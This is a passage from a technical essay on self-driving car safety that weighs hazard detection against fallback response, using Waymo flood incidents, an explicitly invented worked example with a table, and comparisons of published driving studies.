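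What was unfamiliar is also debatable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says that broken traffic lights should be routine for a self-driving car. The unusual part was that so many failed at once, which a novelty score for a single junction would not measure.

An incident in April 2026 is better evidence for the strong claim. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down, but drove on. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. The car detected the hazard but did not respond safely, although one incident cannot show how often the cars fail to detect water. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

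Stopping at the water would have been safer, but a stopped car can still block a street. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### A fair comparison on the same scenes

A fair test would use the same planner and scenes to compare a system that has a perfect detector and a real fallback with one that has a real detector and a perfect fallback. If the strong claim is right and the response is the weaker part, the system with the perfect fallback should fail less often.

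Suppose the planner alone fails in 100 of 1,000 scenes. The detector catches 70 of these failures and gives false alarms in 90 of the other 900 scenes. The fallback prevents failure in 60% of the failing drives it takes over and causes failure in 10% of the good drives it interrupts.

| Detector | Fallback | Failures | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 0 |
| Real | Real | 67 | 160 |
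| Perfect | Real | 40 | 100 |
| Real | Perfect | 30 | 160 |
| Perfect | Perfect | 0 | 100 |

In this invented case, the fallback is weaker than the detector because it fails to rescue 40% of failing drives, while the detector misses only 30%.

With a perfect fallback, an alarm that sounded in every scene would prevent every failure without detecting anything, so the comparison must also penalize each takeover. In the example, the two mixed versions tie if the penalty for a takeover is one-sixth of the penalty for a failure, and the version with the perfect detector does better if it is higher. *VLA Handover* (2026) suggests another solution. It studies robots that hand a task to a larger model on a server, and looks for the alarm threshold that reaches a required success rate with the fewest expected requests to the server.

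Researchers could approximate a perfect alarm in a simulator by running each drive without one, recording when it fails, then repeating it with an alarm a fixed number of seconds before the failure. They would have to try several intervals, because an earlier alarm makes recovery easier. The closest to a perfect fallback is a rule-based expert with full information, such as the one that completed 95% of Fail2Drive's changed routes. Even that expert could not prevent a crash if the car was already too close to a wall when it took over.

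Fail2Drive's paired routes would suit the test, but 100 pairs are enough to detect only a large difference. Suppose the two mixed versions had different outcomes on 30 of the changed routes, with one succeeding on 20 and the other on 10. The first version's success rate would be 10 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 5 points.

Such a test shows which part limits one particular system. A poor detector paired with an excellent fallback would make detection look like the harder problem, so researchers would need to repeat the test with several detectors and several fallbacks.

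### Studies that come close

AdaRIP combines a real detector with an expert, but Filos and colleagues did not test a perfect detector with RIP's own planning. Centaur comes close to comparing different responses with the same detector. The uncertainty measures were similar, but its score fell with the fallback and rose with test-time training.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) pairs an imperfect detector with a fallback that has strong safety assurances. During normal operation, the controller keeps the robot within reach of a recovery set, the states where it can remain safe even if its perception has failed. In simulations, the monitor sometimes triggered the fallback when the robot would have stayed safe without it. The method does not allow a return to normal operation after the fallback starts, so a false alarm ends the task. With a dependable fallback,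 the detector becomes the main weakness, the opposite of what the strong claim would suggest.

*SAH-Drive* (2025) switches between a rule-based planner and a learned one. It tested changes to both the available planners and the switching rule on the same kinds of rare scene. Using only the rule-based planner lowered the score by 88% for overtaking and by 100% at accident sites, while using only the learned planner lowered it by 6% when pedestrians stepped into the road. Simplifying the switching rule also lowered scores, including at accident sites. Good performance at accident sites therefore required both a planner that could get past the accident and a decision to use it.

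In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), prepared driving skills take over from a learned model in difficult situations, and the system returns control only after checking that the model is ready. Without these checks, the car completed 41 of 44 Bench2Drive routes and 14 of 18 harder ones. With a rule-based planner in place of the learned model, it completed only 21 and 6. The checks could therefore have added at most three routes in the first set and four in the second, so how well the car drove mattered much more than when control was returned. However, the checks affect only when a takeover ends, not when it begins, and Bench2Drive's scenarios are mostly familiar to the planners.

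Other results suggest that detection matters more than recovery. In *AutoAgent0*, better object detection raised the success rate more than recovery manoeuvres did. However, this result concerns recognising objects, not novelty, and the order in which the researchers added the parts may have affected the gains.

*Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) examined the failures of a system that takes over from a human driver when risk is high. The system failed in 7% of simulated drives, mostly because the alarm came too late on tracks with sudden sharp bends. Less often, the correction was too weak to bring the vehicle back.

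A late takeover can be blamed on the fallback as well as the alarm, because the fallback determines how early the alarm has to come. An alarm 20 metres before an obstacle is too late for a car that needs 24 metres to stop, but early enough for one that brakes twice as hard.
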